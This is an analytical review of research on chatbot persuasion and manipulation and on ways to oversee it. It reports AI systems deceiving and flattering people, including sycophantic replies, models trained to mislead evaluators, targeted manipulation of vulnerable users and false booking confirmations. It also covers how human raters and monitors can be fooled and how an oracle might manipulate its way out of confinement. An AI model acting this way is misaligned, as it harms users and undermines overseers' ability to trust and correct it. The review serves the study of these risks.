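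But most of the experiments tested only strategies that researchers had already thought of. The closest thing to an open search was the method that chose replies by their predicted effect. A second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change, picked the most promising of at least 12 drafts at every turn. In the open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point. The rest may come from better-chosen arguments or from features that nobody has identified. The method also chose only among the ordinary replies that the chatbot was likely to draft, so it was very unlikely to find anything very strange.

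An overseer who can read all of an AI's claims still has to check them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 12,681 checkable claims in 1,500 conversations, about two per message. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 per conversation. At five minutes per claim, a human fact-checker would need about three hours to check one of these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

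Language models can do this much faster, and the researchers used them to check most of the claims in these studies. In the 2025 experiments, the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparing the average accuracy of two chatbots, but less so for judging a single conversation. If a checker were right about 95% of claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 85% of conversations with 37 claims.

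Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Even a fact-check that caught every false claim therefore wouldn't measure influence, because a conversation that passed could have changed someone's mind as much as one that failed.

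## Field experiments, usage records and incidents from everyday use

In most persuasion experiments so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. People who use a chatbot at home choose their own topics, and few ask it to argue with them about politics. A persuasion method that works well in an experiment may therefore have little effect in everyday use. Other effects may take months of ordinary conversation to appear, and a short experiment would miss them.

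### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to push a political opinion. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, and invited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

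For the next eight weeks, the covert group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on topics like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

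| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

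The covert effect is small, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. It is statistically significant only on the test the researchers had registered in advance, a test only for movement towards the chatbot's side. On the $1,500 proposal, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

One reason for the small effect is that many people never came across the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and some suggested questions about money, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on those who did meet the topic was

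0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still about a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues also made a stricter correction, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points, which gives a corrected effect of 0.068.

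Some of the remaining difference probably arises because the covert chatbot said only a couple of sentences on the subject, which gave people much less to think about than a whole conversation. The overt conversation also had the advantage that people answered the questions immediately after it. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the corrected covert effect was 0.14. These people weren't randomly selected, but the figure suggests that some of the covert effect had faded by the time the researchers measured it.

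Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to increase its effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for the topic went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they moved no further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter, because if every conversation had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the second, too small a difference for the experiment to detect.

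The chatbot had trouble changing opinions on basic income because the subject seldom came up. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. Compared with people who got a balanced account, this group moved 0.17 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. A chatbot that hides its aim can evidently change opinions when people are already discussing the subject.

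### What the covert experiment leaves open

An overseer reading the covert group's logs would have found basic income in about 3.4% of 92,308 conversations, or roughly 3,100. The researchers point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could detect it by checking whether its answers to the same questions had changed. This is a good way to catch an attempt, but the auditors could not have learned from the logs how much it persuaded people. Even with a control group and 2,566 people answering the final survey, the researchers could barely tell the effect from zero.

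The covert group agreed slightly more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and was slightly less inclined to keep using it (by 0.14 points on the same scale). Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter companies from covert persuasion. It might, but the covert group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is not very informative, because the researchers paid people for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

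The experiment tested one instruction about one policy. It provides little evidence about chatbots that draw on slanted sources or that developers have trained to persuade, and such training can be considerably more effective than an instruction. It also didn't test whether months of use make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or more confident in mistaken beliefs about themselves and the people around them. Users raise those subjects themselves, so the chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to influence them.

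Other aspects of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and added features to the service to create opportunities for persuasion. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

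### Counting worrying patterns in Claude conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has records of far more conversations than any experiment can produce, and can search them for effects that researchers would be wrong to cause deliberately. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over eight days in December 2025. They looked for signs of "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

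To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small model first removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

- distorting the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion;
- replacing the user's moral judgement, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" when asked who was right;
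- taking over the user's actions, for example by writing every message in a romance for the user to send.

The model then summarised the flagged conversations, and software grouped similar summaries. In one group, users said that ordinary events, such as technical glitches, were signs that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In its introduction to the study, Anthropic says that Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

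Sharma and colleagues call what they counted disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did next. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but most patients benefit from going. Likewise, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may get one that expresses exactly what they wanted to say.

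The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. People in the second group had typically sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot. But the rates could also overstate Claude's effect. Someone who already suspected their partner of spying might have ended the relationship without any encouragement, and there was no control group to show how many would have.

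The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe counts as a success. When the researchers looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, the classifier flagged some who instead made Claude call them "Master". The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

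### What users thought of these conversations

Users can rate Claude's answers thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, for all three risks, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, probably because many of them had said they regretted it.

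This makes sense, because a person who has just become convinced of something false doesn't know it is false. So a company can't rely on low ratings to find these conversations. But the comparison doesn't show that people prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In the rated conversations, the patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell from the records whether the chatbot was responsible. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The increase began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause.

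### When almost every reply counts as persuasion

How often a pattern appears also depends on how broadly researchers define it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how often chatbots use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They didn't have access to real conversations, so they simulated 6,000, starting from questions posted on Reddit. One language model played the user, in one of 15 styles such as argumentative or emotional, and one of five others answered. The researchers told the answering model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it almost no instructions in the rest.

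Of 7,657 replies that models wrote without being told to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique. The figure was 63.4% for popular replies that people wrote to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique in the models' replies was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of them. The list of 40 techniques also included encouragement, inviting the user to reflect, and "social proof", such as telling a depressed student that 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode.

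A check that flags 99.96% of replies can't help an overseer decide which ones to worry about. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades anyone, and their study involved no real users. The mix of techniques is more informative. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing (presenting facts in a way that favours one conclusion) rose by 18.4 percentage points and invitations to reflect fell by 17.6. An auditor could look for a similar change in a chatbot's answers as a sign that someone had told it to promote something, but would need other evidence to learn whether the promotion had persuaded anyone.

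### Checking usage records against a randomised trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) shows how usage records can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in two ways. One was to run automatic classifiers on more than three million real conversations to detect 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling a user by a pet name. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the cues were 3 to 10 times as common when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed.

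Phang and colleagues ran a four-week trial that assigned people to voice or text at random, and found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. ChatGPT itself produced more of them in text. The researchers conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial may have understated the effect of voice, since many participants had to discuss set topics and most did little more than the required five minutes a day. Even so, it doesn't support the explanation that the usage records seemed to suggest, which is that a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversations.

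The records were better at showing how unevenly emotional use is spread. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half their conversations. An average over all users would hide these few, and a typical experiment might not include any of them. The researchers also matched about 400 users' conversations to their survey answers and found that those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues, so the classifiers did reflect something about how people saw it.

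*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's results for well-being. The 981 people who completed the trial used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had conversations on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They answered questions about how lonely they were, how much they saw other people, and whether they had become dependent on the chatbot.

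About 47% of text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% of replies in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. The chatbot ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its replies in the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text. But among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using text ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on it than those using either voice. A reviewer who judged the transcripts would probably have expected text to be best for people.

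I wouldn't conclude from this that supportive replies are harmful. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, while those given text averaged 4.4, so a text user who reached six minutes was unusually keen. Keen users may have been more prone to dependence from the start, which would make text look worse in a comparison of people with equal usage. Random assignment doesn't protect against this bias once the analysis adjusts for usage, because the assignment itself affected usage.

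People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign this time at random, so it is unclear whether heavy use caused the problems or people with problems used the chatbot more. Phang and colleagues found that people who began with less social contact tended slightly to use it for longer. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant had a chatbot. On average, people became a little less lonely and saw others a little less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

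### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see a problem with the new version, which was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

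The update had passed the company's usual checks:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial of the new version with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company didn't ask its expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the good results from users. It relied on the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

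The trial with users did compare two versions of the model, but it failed because OpenAI measured thumbs up and down, which answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. Flattery can improve all of these. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, which it believes helped cause the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

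OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes.

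Anyone who read a few of the worst replies would have recognised the flattery, so this was mostly a failure to look, not an example of an AI influencing people in a way that nobody could have spotted. OpenAI described the replies and its concern about mental health and impulsive behaviour, but didn't report how the update affected people, such as whether anyone made a worse decision during the few days it was available.

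### Combining the three kinds of evidence

A chatbot's effect on a population depends on how often people encounter an influence and how much it changes them. Usage records are good for measuring how often this happens, and experiments for measuring the size of the change. Velez and colleagues, for example, cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. An overseer who knew only that one overt conversation can move people by 21 percentage points would greatly overestimate how many votes a chatbot was likely to change. But the overseer might overlook how much such conversations can matter to the people who have them if all they knew was that the conversations are rare.

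Both methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. The final survey in the basic income experiment measured opinions on that policy and attitudes to AI, so it would not have shown whether the chatbot made people quarrel with their families. The classifiers in the Claude study found the risks the researchers had defined. Incidents such as the GPT-4o update can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to measure, and the company can then build a test for it.

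But companies hear about incidents mainly when users notice and dislike something. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that it drew complaints within days, while a milder version might have drawn none. In the Claude study, most people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and so had no reason to complain. Phang and colleagues add that some harms may develop only over many conversations and may not be visible in the conversations at all. To find those harms, a company would have to follow the same people over time and ask about their lives away from the chatbot.

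## Studies of training and oversight that rely on a person's judgement

Reviewers who rate a chatbot's answers for its developer have to read them, so the answers can influence the reviewers too. A reviewer may still notice when the chatbot misleads a customer, but if it misleads the reviewers themselves, the developer counts the mistake as a success and trains the model to repeat it.

### Training from human feedback

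Developers commonly shape chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts.
2. People rate the answers, or say which of two is better.
3. Developers train another network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
4. They adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

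Developers want correct and useful answers, but this procedure only raises predicted ratings. It works well as long as better answers get higher ratings. But people in a hurry overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are long, confident or flattering, and the reward model learns to rate answers the same way.

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is then 65%. That rate would rise to 70% if the model answered 60% of the questions correctly, or if its accuracy stayed the same but its wrong answers became convincing enough that raters approved half of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and a developer who looks only at the ratings can't tell them apart.

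### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions on each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question and access to the text. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes per question and the option to run the code.

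The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model based on either general chatbot preferences or people's judgements of similar arguments.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
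| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. With the specialised reward model, evaluators' judgements were less accurate than chance. The evaluators don't seem to have been careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

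In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report that a later check of the code found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problems.

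Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

The evaluators in the original study did have the stories, and they accepted more wrong answers after the training. So the study is evidence that a model can become better at convincing people when its training rewards arguments for being plausible and can't reward them for being true. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers in a further test, it misled evaluators far less often, which fits the critics' explanation.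 But raters may increasingly be in the reward model's position as AI takes on work that few people can check.

### Training on users who are easily influenced

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. OpenAI, for instance, believes such ratings contributed to the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Users' ratings pose an extra risk because the model often has information about the user who will rate it, whereas it usually has none about a paid rater.

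Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. The model had already been through ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in every setting. For example, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

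In those tests, every simulated user's ratings rewarded the harmful behaviour. To make the conversations about personal problems more realistic, the researchers then reduced the share of these vulnerable users to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

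Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

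The users were simulated, since it would have been hard to justify encouraging real people to take drugs. The simulated users may have been unusually easy to please, and the models were small even for 2024. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how many real users would reward such manipulation.

### Whether anyone's judgement is safe

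In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai worries that even an AI that is trying to help could corrupt people's values by accident. Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples and under distributional shift, when they meet situations unlike those they learned from. Dai expects people's values to have similar weaknesses, and sees no reason to assume that only a few gullible people are at risk.

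Altered images affect people's choices only slightly, which is only weak evidence that people's values have such weaknesses. People can think slowly and talk to others before deciding, which should catch many mistakes. This protects them less against a wrong but very persuasive argument, which may still seem right after a lot of thought.

Researchers have proposed protecting an overseer from such influence by limiting what the overseer sees, adding an opposing argument, or changing what the AI gains by influencing people.

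### Showing each judge only a small piece

Paul Christiano, in *Universality and Security Amplification*, proposes dividing a difficult question among many people so that nobody sees enough to be misled. To judge whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, for example, one person might only have to find out when it happened. That person wouldn't know the larger question, since the same date could also matter to a question about the Spanish flu.

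Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely someone would be to come up with it when inventing questions at random:

complexity of *Q* = −log(probability of *Q*)

An "attack" is a message that makes a person stop cooperating honestly. The hope is that the pieces people need to see are all simpler than the simplest attack, so that no piece can contain one. Christiano would feel fairly safe if judges saw only questions simple enough to turn up within about 10⁸ random tries, but unsafe if the limit were 10³⁰ tries.

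The lower figure, 100 million questions, is small enough to test. Christiano estimates that a person trying one question every 30 seconds could try about 200,000 in a year, so 500 people could try 100 million in a year. Christiano suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so far fewer questions might be needed.

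However, each judge sees very little. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calculates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple grey picture. Saunders calls someone who works under such limits a low-bandwidth overseer. Christiano admits that some abilities would be lost. For example, a translator who is never allowed to see a whole sentence will translate it badly, and might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

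Saunders mainly objects that people often rely on knowledge they can't put into words and can use only when they see the whole task. Without that knowledge, somebody would have to work out explicit methods for reasoning about difficult questions, including philosophical ones, before the system could be trusted with them. Splitting up the material could also hide the problem. A reviewer who checks only whether supplement A works on the first night doesn't see the chatbot's remark about a big week at work, so they can't be swayed by it or judge whether it was fair.

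### Having a second AI argue back

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has made the better case. Developers could then train both systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can judge both points even if they wouldn't have thought of them.

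The hope behind debate is that lying is a losing strategy, because an opponent can expose the lie. Irving and Askell tried this with people arguing over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the debaters' claims, the rectangles they drew, and one pixel that each debater revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won, by narrowing the disagreement until a single pixel could settle it.

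Irving and Askell warn that debate could also make a judge's weaknesses worse. If a judge readily accepts flattering or prejudiced arguments, systems trained to win will supply them. They suspect that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it, and that only experiments with people can show whether most people are above it. AI couldn't debate well when they wrote, so they suggested using human debaters. In one informal trial about computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge picked the liar. Letting a judge ask questions fixed this in the next trial. They also stress that such experiments need skilled debaters, because an honest debater's victory over an unskilled liar proves little.

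AI can now play the debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be true or false.

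| | Judges who were right before | Judges who were right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

When the single adviser argued for a false answer, 51% of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up. When it argued for the right answer, it persuaded 75% of those who had started with a wrong one. People with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. Sceptics also did somewhat better with debate than with the adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

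The 16-point gain in the newer study probably overstates what debate can do. The judges happened to start below 50%, and guessing again would on average have moved them back up towards it. Debate's final advantage over the adviser was about 9 points. Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges applied what they had learned to related questions, but the improvement there wasn't statistically significant. Groups of judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

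Even after a debate, people were wrong in about 30% of cases in one study and 42% in the other. An overseer would also be tempted to use AI judges, which are cheaper, but their results were mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, better than the human judges.

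In these studies, the researchers told the models what to argue but didn't train them to win. Training could make debaters better at exposing lies or at exploiting the judge, and early results suggest it can do both. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's flaws. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

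Debate may also become less reliable as the gap between the AI and its overseer grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled oversight with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. When the AI had that lead over its original overseer, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time, even with help from models of intermediate strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate did best of the four methods in that comparison, but that all four got worse as the AI became stronger.

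### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

In this field, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that at least one of an oracle's possible answers would manipulate people into letting the oracle out of its confinement, and they design a reward that makes giving that answer pointless.

Most of the time, the oracle answers, receives no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

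*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average for an honest best estimate. Since the oracle earns nothing from an answer that people read, it gains nothing by influencing them.

This also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast of *o* changes the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*, because investors and customers react to it. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5, whereas the unread oracle predicts 6.

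But if people then read the forecast of 6, the profit will be 7.8 and the forecast will be wrong. In an experiment with 26 such companies, a small neural network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For some questions, it is an advantage if reading a forecast makes it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future risk ought to make itself false, because people who read it can prevent the harm.

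The method works only for questions that an automatic scorer can settle later. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must be prepared to carry out the treatment and measure the result even when the answer stays hidden. They also must not ask another oracle the same question, because its answer could influence events. The method doesn't work for a user who wants advice about a sister, because there is no agreed result to score. It removes the oracle's reward for influencing readers, but the answer can still influence them, as when a forecast starts a panic.

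### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a similar idea to AI systems that act repeatedly. They start by marking part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They then train the system to maximise the reward it would get if its actions had not affected that part:

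reward for action *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z* under the default action)

Here *U* is the ordinary reward and *Z* is the delicate part, such as the person's beliefs. The system still responds to people's beliefs, but gets no reward for results it achieves by changing them.

The paper's simplest example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the new objective, the person still counts as being on the path even after a push, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot will use the short route.

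Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. An ordinary system gradually made users' tastes more predictable, which made the users easier to please. The new objective slowed this drift but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The objective didn't reduce accuracy much, and it added less than 15% to the training time. It removes only the incentive to change people, so it is safe only if the changes that happen as side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove.

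If the method were applied to people who rate a chatbot, it would also give the chatbot no credit for honestly persuading or teaching them. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a medicine is dangerous, and the chatbot corrects them with good evidence. The training would score that answer as if the rater still held the false belief, and might well penalize it.

The calculation is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing what the person would have believed if the AI had acted differently. An overseer can't determine an effect from a log because this same information is missing. In a simulation, the programmer can get it by running the same imaginary user twice. Farquhar and colleagues explain that with real people, even experiments can't identify the required effect beyond a single step without further assumptions.

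## Trials and rules that measure the effect or warn the user

Before releasing a model, a company can estimate its average effect on people by testing it on volunteers and comparing them with a control group. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it checks for in its most advanced models.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and doing so could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it.

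Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, Google won't release it until an internal body has approved a written argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, because manipulation does harm slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

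The threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others, but not a chatbot that learns flattery from its users' ratings, as GPT-4o did. In April 2026 Google introduced an earlier trigger, for harm that is significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and to models that might evade human control, but not to manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied its test. Google recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards with arguments for one side. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models didn't differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Google relied mainly on the results from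 people and concluded that the new model was not close to the alert threshold.

This order of priority is right for a threshold about effects, but the trial was small. If the chatbot users were split evenly between the two models, and about half of them changed their minds, the trial would often have missed a difference of less than about 14 percentage points.

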